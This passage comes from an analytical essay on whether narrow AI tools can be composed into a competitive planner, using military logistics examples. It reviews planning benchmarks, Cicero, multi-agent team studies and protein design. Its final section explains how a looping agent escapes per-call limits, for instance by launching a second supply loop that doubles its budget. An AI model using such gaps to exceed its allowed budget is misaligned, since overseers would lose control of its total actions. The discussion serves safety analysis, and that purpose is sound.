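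SIPE-2 handled trade-offs poorly. It treated every constraint as absolute, so when it could not satisfy them all, it had no way to give up the least important one. It also did not represent how long actions take. Later planners can handle durations and costs, but people still have to supply the costs.

### What DART did in the Gulf War

By the time of that demonstration, U.S. Transportation Command had already used a more modest product of the same research programme in a war. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped it work out how to move forces to the Persian Gulf. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that developers built a working version in an intensive effort in autumn 1990. Transportation Command and U.S. European Command used it that winter.

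DART worked on deployment databases, in which each entry describes a unit or cargo, its route and its dates. An officer loaded a database and specified how many aircraft and ships of each type were available, which ports they could use and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. DART then ran a simulation and displayed the results, including late arrivals, in graphs and reports. The officer changed some entries, often many at once, and ran it again. With the older systems, days often passed between a simulation and the resulting changes. Berliner and his co-authors put the time at minutes for DART and similar new tools.

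The specification required DART to let users edit a medium-sized, 30-day plan of about 7,000 entries within six hours, and to let a crisis team analyse three courses of action in two hours. It allowed for plans of up to 40,000 entries. These were design requirements, so they don't show how much DART handled during the war.

A separate system scheduled the enormous airlift for Operation Desert Storm. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* gives an average of more than 100 air missions a day, each typically lasting three days and visiting at least seven airfields.

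DART edited and tested plans that people had written, so it was not a planner in the classical sense. According to Skidmore, commanders' staffs still built their plans by hand, and no system that generated plans from goals was in operational use anywhere in the military. People considered the technology immature, and officers wanted to stay in charge. If DART predicted that a tank brigade would arrive four days late, officers had to decide whether to delay the attack, take ships from another unit or attack without the brigade. Berliner and colleagues thought the main limit on analysis was now "the ability of the planner to use the new tools", meaning the human planner.

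The 1992 demonstration connected the two kinds of system. The planner built on SIPE-2 listed the major forces, another module added their support units and supplies, and DART tested whether the available transport could carry them. The demonstrators then showed how changing the high-level plan could fix a problem DART had found. The combined system worked, at least on a prepared scenario, but it relied on the knowledge SRI's engineers had put into it.

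### Sharing trucks without understanding them

Officers using DART had to settle competing claims on transport themselves, but a very simple mechanism can settle some such claims. Suppose the headquarters has 7 trucks and two services want them. The resupply service values *x* trucks at 12*x* − *x*². The strike service, which needs trucks to carry shells, values *y* trucks at 10*y* − *y*². To each service, every extra truck is worth less than the one before. If trucks were free, the resupply service would ask for 6 and the strike service for 5, which is 4 more than the headquarters has.

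A coordinator that knows neither formula can solve this by announcing a price per truck and raising it until the services stop asking for too many. At price *p*, the resupply service gets the most value after paying by taking (12 − *p*)/2 trucks, and the strike service by taking (10 − *p*)/2. At a price of 2 they ask for 5 and 4, which is too many. At a price of 4 they ask for 4 and 3, so the coordinator stops raising the price.

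The two shares are worth 32 and 21, or 53 in total, and no other split does better. Moving one truck in either direction reduces the total to 51. The reason is general. At a price of 4, each service has chosen the number of trucks that gives it the most value after payment, so no other split can give a greater combined value after payment. Every split of the 7 trucks costs 28, so no other split can give a greater combined value before payment either.

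Mathematicians call this method dual decomposition. It breaks a large problem into smaller ones linked by a price. The coordinator settles the trade-off between supplying the division and striking the enemy, and it handles only a price and two requests. This supports Drexler's claim that integration can be a bounded service, since the coordinator is clearly not an agent with plans of its own.

The method works here because each service can take slightly fewer trucks when the price rises. It can fail when each job needs all its trucks or none. Suppose job A needs 5 trucks and is worth 30, job B needs 4 and is worth 26, and job C needs 3 and is worth 15. The best choice is B and C, which use all 7 trucks and are worth 41, but no single price produces it. C is worth 5 per truck and A is worth 6, so any price low enough for C is also low enough for A, and the three jobs together need 12 trucks.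 Between 5 and 6, A and B need 9. Just above 6, only B remains, and the coordinator stops with three trucks idle and a total value of 26.

A narrow program can still solve this problem by checking all eight combinations of jobs. It needs more information than the price-setter did, namely the size and value of every job. It may also need much more time, because each extra job doubles the number of combinations, and 40 jobs have about a trillion. Good search methods can rule out most of these without checking them individually. So a price doesn't work for these indivisible jobs, but choosing among them doesn't require general understanding.

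Somebody must decide what a strike is worth in units of resupply before the bidding starts. If the general decides that strikes matter twice as much, the strike service's formula becomes 20*y* − 2*y*², and the best split in whole trucks changes from 4 and 3 to 3 and 4. The coordinator can find the best split for either valuation, but it can't determine which valuation suits the battle.

Somebody also chose to price trucks. If the only bridge can carry just three loaded trucks before it needs repair, the coordinator will still assign all seven at a price of 4. Engineers could add a price for crossings once they knew about the weakness, but they would never learn of it from the bidding for trucks.

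### When splitting works

Whether a problem can be split depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. He imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

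Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next. The price of a truck works like one of these thermometers, because it combines all the information the resupply service needs about the strike service into one number.

A division's supply over a month may be nearly decomposable. Each brigade's need for fuel depends mainly on what it is doing, and the other brigades affect its supply mostly by drawing on the same stock. During a river crossing, however, the truck scheduler needs information about which bridge site the engineers are using, and totals and averages don't include that. Ngo's claim that complex tasks don't split is therefore much more convincing for the crossing than for the month's supplies.

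Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough. Hierarchical planning depends on similar feedback, saving work when the planner can tell that one part of a plan is sound before finishing the rest. If a fuel schedule is sound only when a certain bridge survives, and the strikes on bridges are still undecided, the planner cannot yet tell whether the schedule is sound.

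Once a problem is written in a formal language, a program can look for these divisions itself by checking which actions depend on the same facts. But it can find only interactions that are in the description. If nobody has recorded that heavy trucks damage the bridge, the program will treat supply and bridge repair as separate problems.

### Language models that plan

Until recently, specialists had to write these descriptions. Language models offered a way to avoid this, either by planning directly from a request in ordinary language or by writing the description for a classical planner.

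Early results with direct planning were poor. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model in their tests, could be carried out and reached the goal. They distinguished knowing what usually goes into a plan from assembling the steps so that they don't interfere with each other. A model can list everything a wedding needs but schedule the hall for a day when the caterer is unavailable. They thought that people who credited the models with planning had often mistaken this general knowledge for it.

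Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, has a language model propose plans and separate critics check them. The critics' feedback goes back to the model, which proposes a new plan. This is close to the generate-and-test loop in Drexler's design system. With a program called VAL checking the plans, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds in Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and to 70% in a logistics problem. It reached only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names in Blocks World. People took no part in the loop, but they had to check the description of each new domain and help fill in each incomplete request.

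Kambhampati and colleagues compared this arrangement to NASA mission planning, in which each reviewer can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view. The headquarters' tools could serve as critics of this kind. The scheduler, for example, could reject any plan that leaves the fuel on the wrong side of the river. But several plans may pass every critic, and something still has to choose between them.

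The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Corrêa and colleagues gave models and classical planners 360 new tasks from eight domains of an international planning competition. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while each planner had 30 minutes and a modest amount of memory. They checked the models' plans with the plan validator VAL, then repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings.

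| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes an earlier round of this work as a turning point in the debate. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the domains from their structure even with random names, so memory may have helped it in those. In the four it did not recognise, it lost only seven tasks in total. It can evidently plan a good deal without help from the meanings of words.

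The comparison also shows that this kind of task requires little general understanding. A classical planner running on one processor core nearly matched the best model, often within seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The models were weakest in a domain where several planetary rovers must collect samples, take pictures and send back data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of its 45 tasks and LAMA solved 34, though newer models may well have closed the gap. The rover domain is probably the one most like the headquarters' problem, because it combines several machines with several kinds of work.

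A smaller-scale experiment suggests that planning ability has separate components. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some questions asked whether an action was possible or what it would change. Others asked whether a state could be reached or what had to happen before a goal could be achieved. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers to the first kind of question but did little for the second. The statistical model that best fitted the results multiplies two probabilities, one for each ability. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 improves it only to about 0.30.

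An integrator needs both abilities because it has to determine whether the division can reach the port by Friday before deciding which truck leaves first. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest models, so their result may not apply to an integrator that a military would buy today.

### Language models that write the planner's description

A language model that writes PDDL can leave the search for a plan to a classical planner. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) points out that this separates understanding the request from solving the resulting problem. If the PDDL description is right, the planner's output is certain to reach the goal.

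In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind and tested it on 106 problems from four domains. The system received an ordinary description of the setting, the names of the actions, the starting situation and the goal, and had to work out the actions' preconditions and effects itself. Its plans solved 95 problems, or 89.6%. The same language model solved 79 when it planned directly, and 48 with the better of two earlier methods for writing descriptions.

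Laule and colleagues compared two versions of their system that had the same tools. One was a fixed pipeline that used the tools in a set order, with loops for correcting errors, and it solved 60 problems. In the other, the language model chose its next step after seeing what had gone wrong, and this version solved 95. The versions had unequal budgets and the researchers ran each only once per problem, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that letting the model choose its next step helps even on a task as narrow as writing two files.

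In 9 of the 11 remaining failures, the planner found a plan, but it did not work when the researchers ran it in a simulation of the task, because the description the planner had searched was faulty. One typical description let a robot take a ring from underneath another ring on the same peg, because it omitted the fact that the upper ring was in the way. Laule and colleagues caught many such errors by having a language model compare each plan with the original request. Without that check, the system solved 73 problems instead of 95.

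Goals can go wrong in the same way. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that language models wrote formal goals even for requests that the planner's language could not express, although the prompt had warned about such requests. "Take the port without turning the city against us" may be one. A model might translate it as "port taken, no civilian buildings destroyed", and the planner could then satisfy both conditions with a plan in which soldiers requisition the city's food.

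General knowledge can also be built into a planner beforehand. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write small programs that estimate the distance to the goal in a given domain. They kept the program that did best on practice tasks and used it on new ones. A basic teaching planner with heuristics from DeepSeek-R1 did better than a highly optimised planner with its commonly used heuristics. The planner then runs without the language model, so the headquarters could have a general system write the heuristics in peacetime and run only the narrow planner in battle.

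### Which parts of planning are narrow

Narrow programs can search for a sequence of actions, check one, divide scarce trucks once somebody has stated what they are worth, and repair a plan when an expected condition fails. None of this requires understanding what a truck is. These tasks make up a large part of what the five tools left undone at the river, including ordering the steps and much of the replanning. Soares's claim that intelligence has an indivisible heart does not fit this part of planning well.

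Writing the description is different, because the person or system that writes it has to know what could matter. The relevant facts might include the strength of the bridge, the mood of the city or the enemy's ferries, and no list made in advance covers them all. So far, officers, engineers and language models have done this work, and all of them have broad knowledge. But the language model in PDDLCoder, like Drexler's translation program, applies broad knowledge to a bounded task. It writes two files and stops after at most 50 rounds.

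That job is harder to limit in war. The planner would miss ferries that nobody had described, just as a fixed pipeline would, because none of its expected conditions would fail. Someone has to keep comparing the description with the world throughout the operation and rewrite it when they no longer match. If a language model does this, it also needs some authority to decide which reports deserve attention and how much a new fact should change the value of a strike. A commander can still limit that authority to one crossing and leave the valuations to the staff, but must then wait for their answer each time.

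## Whether composed specialists match a general system

A 20-step job in which each step succeeds 95% of the time will succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20) if a single wrong step ruins it and nobody catches the mistake. If a checker catches 80% of errors and the system retries each of those steps once, the success rate rises to 98.8% per step and 79% for the whole job.

The same arithmetic shows how reliable handovers must be for a team of specialists to beat one general system. Suppose a general model succeeds at each of 20 steps 95% of the time, while specialists succeed 98% of the time. The general model finishes 36% of jobs. The specialists would finish 67% if every handover between them succeeded. If each of the 19 handovers succeeds 98% of the time, they finish 45%. At 95%, they finish only 25%, fewer than the general model, even though they are better at every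 step. The two are level when each handover succeeds just under 97% of the time.

Whether real systems fall above or below that level is an empirical question, and the answer depends on their parts. A headquarters can connect narrow tools, such as an image recogniser and a truck scheduler, or it can give several copies of a general language model narrow roles, such as searching or checking. People call both arrangements teams of specialists, but nearly all recent measurements are of general models in narrow roles.

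### Cicero's designed handover

The best-documented success with narrow parts is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then all give their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, so a player who can't make agreements will struggle. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe dividing the work between a strategy module that chooses moves and a dialogue module that writes messages.

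An "intent" connects the modules by listing the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it seeks from the player it is writing to. If the list includes a move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the dialogue module asks Italy for that support. The dialogue module therefore doesn't have to work out which moves are legal or wise.

The 12.9 million human messages the researchers had collected did not come with intents attached, so they trained a separate model to label every message. It learned from games in which the players seemed to be telling the truth to read a conversation and predict what orders the two players would give if the talk stopped there. On a small test set, 97% of the labels matched what the message was about, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The dialogue module, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, learned to write the message that went with each label.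 During play, the strategy module supplied the intents instead.

To choose moves, the strategy module has to predict what the other players will do. It assumes that people partly follow their interests and partly do what people usually do. In its simplest form, the module's predicted probability for each move is proportional to *τ* × e^(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the move's value to the player and *τ* is the probability that a typical human would make it after the same conversation on the same board. A larger *λ* gives more weight to *τ*. Suppose typical players in England's position attack 20% of the time and otherwise keep the peace, and attacking is worth 0.5 to England and peace 0.3. The predicted chance of an attack is then 23% if *λ* is 1 and 65% if *λ* is 0.1.

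Conversation affects the plan through *τ*. In one test position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and it pulled back its own. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack and held its ground. When England agreed on condition that Cicero give up two valuable positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

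Bakhtin and colleagues then filtered the messages. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test. Another filter caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent, and a third rejected messages that would give away too much to an enemy.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know they were playing against an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Experts also rated messages written in 126 situations, with and without the intent. With the intent, 93% of the messages were consistent with Cicero's plan and 37% were of notably high quality, compared with 83% and 29% without it. Passing on the intent therefore improved the messages, though this test did not measure whether it helped Cicero win more games.

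Narrow parts joined by a fixed program can therefore combine two very different skills at a high level. Diplomacy suited this approach because it has a complete list of legal moves and a score that settles every trade-off. Meta's researchers also did the hardest integration beforehand by making strategy control dialogue and defining what an intent would contain. Because an intent in this design lists moves, the strategy module could not direct the dialogue module to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal a secret at a useful moment. It also didn't account for how a message might affect a friendship later in the game. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the whole system is an agent, though its parts are narrow and its aims end with the game.

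### A general model in charge of narrow ones

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) replaced the designed handover with a general language model. ChatGPT planned the subtasks for a request and chose a narrow model for each from Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, by reading the models' descriptions. The chosen models carried out the subtasks, and ChatGPT summarised the results. To describe a photograph aloud, for example, such a system could send the picture to a captioning model and the caption to a speech model.

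This is very close to the headquarters with an AI model as its integrator. Written descriptions and ordinary language connected the tools, so nobody had to design a handover for each pair. This also made the system depend on those descriptions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their information private, including choices that depend on how a description is worded and useful abilities that nobody finds. A target ranker might never get used if its supplier describes it badly.

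Shen and colleagues showed that a general model can direct narrow ones across language, vision and speech. Comparing this system with the general model alone would not have been informative in early 2023, because ChatGPT could process only text. General models can now do much of what ChatGPT had to delegate, including reading images. A single general model with a set of tools has usually replaced both designs, and it examines each result before choosing the next step. Biomni, the biomedical system that Drexler cites, works this way. When one model seems insufficient, developers add more copies and give them different roles.

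### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when the extra copies help. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. The baseline was a single model using tools in a loop. In one type of team, three agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator divided the task among three agents and checked their work. They also tried teams whose members debated each other, with and without an orchestrator. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by the single agent and by two of the team designs.

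| Task | One agent | Team without an integrator | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Averaged over the six tasks, the single agent solved 45.5%, the team with an orchestrator 44% and the team without an integrator 38%. These averages combine a large gain from using a team in finance with a large loss in Minecraft. A financial question is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third studies the company's operations. The single agent had to do these in turn and ran out of room to examine them in depth.

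Crafting an object takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up took a single step. It assigned a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Kim and colleagues attribute the team's worse performance to having to compress information into messages, whereas a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory.

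Supplying the division for a month resembles the finance task, and the river crossing is more like Minecraft, though it involves far more work than three moves on a crafting grid, so each member of a team has more to do. But the crossing also has many more points at which one member needs to know exactly what another has just changed.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task, because there is too little left to gain. They call this their most robust result, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The term linking a single agent's score to the effect of adding agents is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once they account for having only six kinds of task. Single agents scored below the threshold in web research and command-line work, yet an orchestrator did not help with either. Three newer models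 do fit the pattern in web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

The computing budgets in this comparison were also less equal than they look, and if they favoured either side, it was the teams. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the single agent could take at most ten steps, while the orchestrator's three agents could each take three steps in up to five rounds, or 45 in all. By their count, the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

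The team members were general models with the same tools and different instructions, not specialists in the way a truck scheduler is. Such a team gains from working in parallel and from checking, but its members have no skills that the single agent lacks. The results are therefore good evidence of how much overhead coordination adds, but we can learn little from them about what narrow tools could contribute.

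### What goes wrong between agents

In the study, agents working without an integrator amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation their coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers they gave. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. The amplification estimate also did not help predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination.

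Orchestrators seem to catch some kinds of mistake. Single agents forgot or ignored something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were rare in teams that had an orchestrator but no direct talk between members, at 1.8%. They reached 12.4% in teams that had both, because more communication gave members more chances to misunderstand one another.

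Cemri and colleagues looked at failures more closely in their 2025 study *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their collection grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven widely used systems, and they sorted the failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of more than 200 runs, about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the task and the roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of results.

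At the headquarters, these failures would be an order that omits the cranes, a scheduler that never receives the ranker's choice of bridge to destroy, and a plan that nobody tests before the attack. Better tools would not prevent any of them. Cemri and colleagues argue that stronger models won't be enough either, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a poorly organised group. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that the same researchers tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but found that these alone were insufficient. A catalogue of failures also can't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

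How a team is connected affects which mistakes get through. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of language models that estimated probabilities. In one case, a pipeline produced a confident estimate from thin evidence because no stage checked what earlier stages had passed on. In another, agents criticised each other's answers until they dropped a correct minority opinion. Adding critics to fix the first problem could easily create the second.

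Some failures are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually poor result from one multi-agent method running on a model with 14 billion parameters. In 57% of the failures on a mathematics test, the agents had not written their output in the required format, so the system never produced an answer. Stronger models make this mistake less often, but a conventional scheduler that always fills in the same table can't make it at all. Experiments on teams of general models don't measure this advantage of narrow tools.

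### Weakening or removing the integrator

If integration is the hard part, a weak integrator should lower a team's performance more than weak workers do. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by mixing stronger and weaker models from the same company on 100 web research questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each team answered correctly.

| Models from | Strong orchestrator, strong workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers |
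|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34 | 21 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 43 | 42 | 37 |
| Google | 37 | 23 | 18 |

The teams with weak orchestrators did slightly better than the teams with weak workers in all three cases. The differences were only two to five points on 100 questions, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the orchestrator matters more than the workers. Weakening the orchestrator still lowered the scores of OpenAI's and Google's teams by 13 and 14 points. The effect on Anthropic's team is unclear because the paper reports the all-strong team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another.

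Weak orchestrators may do better at web research than at other tasks. Once a question has been split into searches, most of the difficulty is in finding and reading the right pages, which is the workers' job. In the river example, much more of the difficulty is in deciding what the division should do about the bridge. The experiment shows that an integrator can be less capable than the systems it directs, as Drexler expected. But even the weakest orchestrator tested was a general language model with wide knowledge of the world, so the experiment doesn't show that an integrator can be narrow.

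Removing the integrator made the teams perform worse on five of the six tasks in the main experiment and better only on command-line work. The agents without an integrator were nearly identical and worked on the same problem, so the teams mainly lost checking and synthesis. A team of five different tools would lose more, because a program that prints a target list followed by a truck timetable hasn't combined them into an attack plan.

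Laule and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of a narrow integrator. A fixed pipeline solved far fewer planning problems than a language model that had the same tools but chose its own next step. The test problems were tidy, and a pipeline would face more unexpected events in a battle.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* considers agents that share no orchestrator or workspace. One failure it describes is delegation without integration, in which agents hand out work but never combine the results. This also happens in teams that have an orchestrator, so having one does not guarantee integration.

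### What coordination costs

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took 7.2 reasoning turns on average, and a team with an orchestrator took 27.7. They fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. On that curve, three agents would need about 24 turns, six about 69, and ten about 157. The curve comes from averages over quite different designs, so it is a rough guide at best.

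The best team size depends on the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of agents develop applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones. Total token use rose with team size, even below eight agents.

In 2025, Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, in which a lead model sends others to search in parallel. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the system uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That can be worthwhile for a company deciding on a large purchase, where the expense may be trivial, but it isn't trivial for a headquarters that has to answer thousands of small questions a day on limited computing power.

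Routing can make composition much cheaper. Suppose a small model costs $1 a request, a large one costs $10, and the small one can handle 80 of every 100 requests. A router that sends those 80 to the small model and the rest to the large one cuts the bill for 100 requests from $1,000 to $280. Kim and colleagues cite a system by Zhang and colleagues that chooses a suitable arrangement of agents for each request and performs comparably to other systems at 6% to 45% of their cost. Routing works well when requests are separate, unlike the parts of a river crossing.

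Choosing a team design is itself part of integration, and Kim and colleagues tried to do it with a formula. Given a model, a task and measurements of each design, the formula predicted the best design in 87% of combinations that weren't used to build it. When they applied it to the three newer models, it predicted every time that the design combining an orchestrator with direct communication between agents would be best, but that design never was. A simple router like this is reliable on cases similar to those it was built from, but for models outside that range, the researchers had to run the teams to find out which design was best.

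Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which teams helped less as models improved, and the best single models often beat teams. Most of these measurements used models from 2025. A current model working alone would do far better on the same tasks, but it would also do better as an orchestrator or a worker, and people would give it harder work, so the old scores don't establish how today's teams would compare with a single model.

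### General and specialised models in protein design

Protein design is a good field for assessing the value of truly narrow tools, because biologists have excellent ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models could do some of this work by reasoning and writing code. This was also a change of approach, since OpenAI had earlier trained a separate model for proteins, GPT-4b micro.

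The task in the first laboratory experiment was to create small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then worked out sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into those shapes, and selected the candidates worth testing. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, had reported 19%. The two experiments were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the general model designed shapes better.

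GPT-6.2 did well in the second experiment, where it rewrote sequences for existing proteins. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions still attached to their target. For five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still attached to their target.

In computer tests, the general models have begun to overtake the specialists. On a test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion's 27.8%, while a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7%. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026), another Chinese report, reports that GPT-6.2 scored about 93% at predicting how small molecules fit onto proteins, against 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. When OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, it warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, since a better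 score may not make a model more useful in practice, and the warning applies equally to these results.

The first experiment combined general and narrow systems differently from HuggingGPT. The general model took over a specialist's job at the start of the process, and narrow models did the later steps, including screening with programs such as Boltz-2 and ESMFold2. The order of work (shape, sequence, screening) was already standard in the field, so no one had to invent that part of the integration.

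The narrow tools stayed in use longest as checkers, perhaps because a checker has a fixed question to answer, such as whether a sequence will fold into a given shape, and doesn't need information about what the protein is for. Designing a shape draws on more kinds of knowledge, which suits a general model. At the headquarters, a program that tests whether trucks can cross a bridge in time might likewise stay useful long after a general model had replaced the drafting tool.

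### Where this leaves the three positions

The evidence supports Drexler's view that integration can be a bounded service. Cicero's strategy module steered another system without broad understanding, and the orchestrators in the finance task split one question, checked the answers and stopped. Weak orchestrators with strong workers did at least as well as the reverse pairing. But outside a game with fixed rules, the integrators that did well were general language models. The evidence is much stronger for integrators with bounded tasks than for integrators that are themselves narrow, so it fits Drexler's later writings better than his 2019 report.

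The Minecraft results fit Ngo's claim that some work can't be divided, and they weaken the hope that many easily checked services could always be combined into a competitive system. They don't support the claim that a competitive system needs aims of its own. The single agent that beat the teams could take at most ten steps and had no stake in what happened afterwards. Its advantage over the teams was a shared memory of the task, which a system can have without any long-term goal.

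The patchwork hypothesis concerns networks whose members have different skills, so teams of nearly identical models can't test it properly. In finance, a network did much better than one member, but the gains came mostly from dividing up work that each member could have done. Protein design is a better example of complementary skills, though it covers only one subject and people set the order of work.

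Kim and colleagues tested one team that combined models from two companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers. It answered 17% of the web research questions, about half as many as a team using either model alone. The researchers don't explain the drop. If this single result is typical, agents from different suppliers would need much more than a common messaging standard to pool their abilities.

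## Whether limits on each part limit the whole

General language models with bounded tasks were the best integrators in those comparisons. A headquarters that uses one relies on those bounds for safety, so it matters whether limits on each part still limit the whole when the parts work together. Some do, but others stop being effective once something calls the same part repeatedly.

### A loop that keeps a depot stocked

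Suppose the headquarters builds a small supply system from five parts. A text file contains the words "keep the depot stocked" and a target of 100 tonnes of fuel. A timer goes off every hour. A planner then reads the file and a log of what has happened, returns one next step, and stops. An executor passes that step to the truck drivers and stops. Each truck carries five tonnes, and the planner may send no more than five trucks each time it runs.

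| Hour | What the log shows | Planner's next step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 tonnes in stock | Send 5 trucks by the north road | 25 tonnes arrive |
| 2 | 75 tonnes | Send 5 trucks by the north road | Trucks turn back where the road is cut |
| 3 | 75 tonnes, north road cut | Send 5 trucks by the ferry | 25 tonnes arrive |
| 4 | 100 tonnes | Do nothing | Brigades draw 15 tonnes |
| 5 | 85 tonnes, north road cut | Send 3 trucks by the ferry | 15 tonnes arrive |

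Each call is a bounded task. The planner finishes in seconds and gains nothing if the fuel arrives. Yet the system will keep filling the depot as long as it has power, and if the enemy cuts one road it will take another, although nobody wrote an instruction about detours. The file stores the lasting aim, and the timer keeps the system working towards it.

This case is harder to supervise than Dai's plan maker and plan executor because there is no written plan to read. The depot planner returns only the next step, and each step looks like ordinary supply work.

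Commercial AI agents have much the same design. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes a language model as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls except what its caller puts back into the prompt. The loop around the model makes it an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to keep a record of past attempts outside the model, which can be a plain text file, and warns that a loop without one will retry approaches that have already failed. Without its log, the depot planner might keep sending five trucks up the north road every hour.

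The limit of five trucks per call doesn't cap the total, because nothing limits the number of calls. Over 1,000 calls, or about six weeks, the planner can send 5,000 truckloads without breaking its rule. A budget on the whole loop does cap the total. If the executor counts departures and refuses to send any after the 200th, the planner can't send more than 200 truckloads, however many calls it makes.

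*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that get stuck in endless loops, concludes that having a loop matters less than whether an effective limit covers its whole feedback path. The main toolkits for building agents already offer such limits, but it is easy to leave a gap. Suppose the planner can also start other services and launches a second depot loop with 200 departures of its own. Each loop stays within its limit, but the total doubles. The count has to include everything the loop sets in motion, such as hired lorries, and somebody has to identify those things in advance.

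### Which of these systems is an agent

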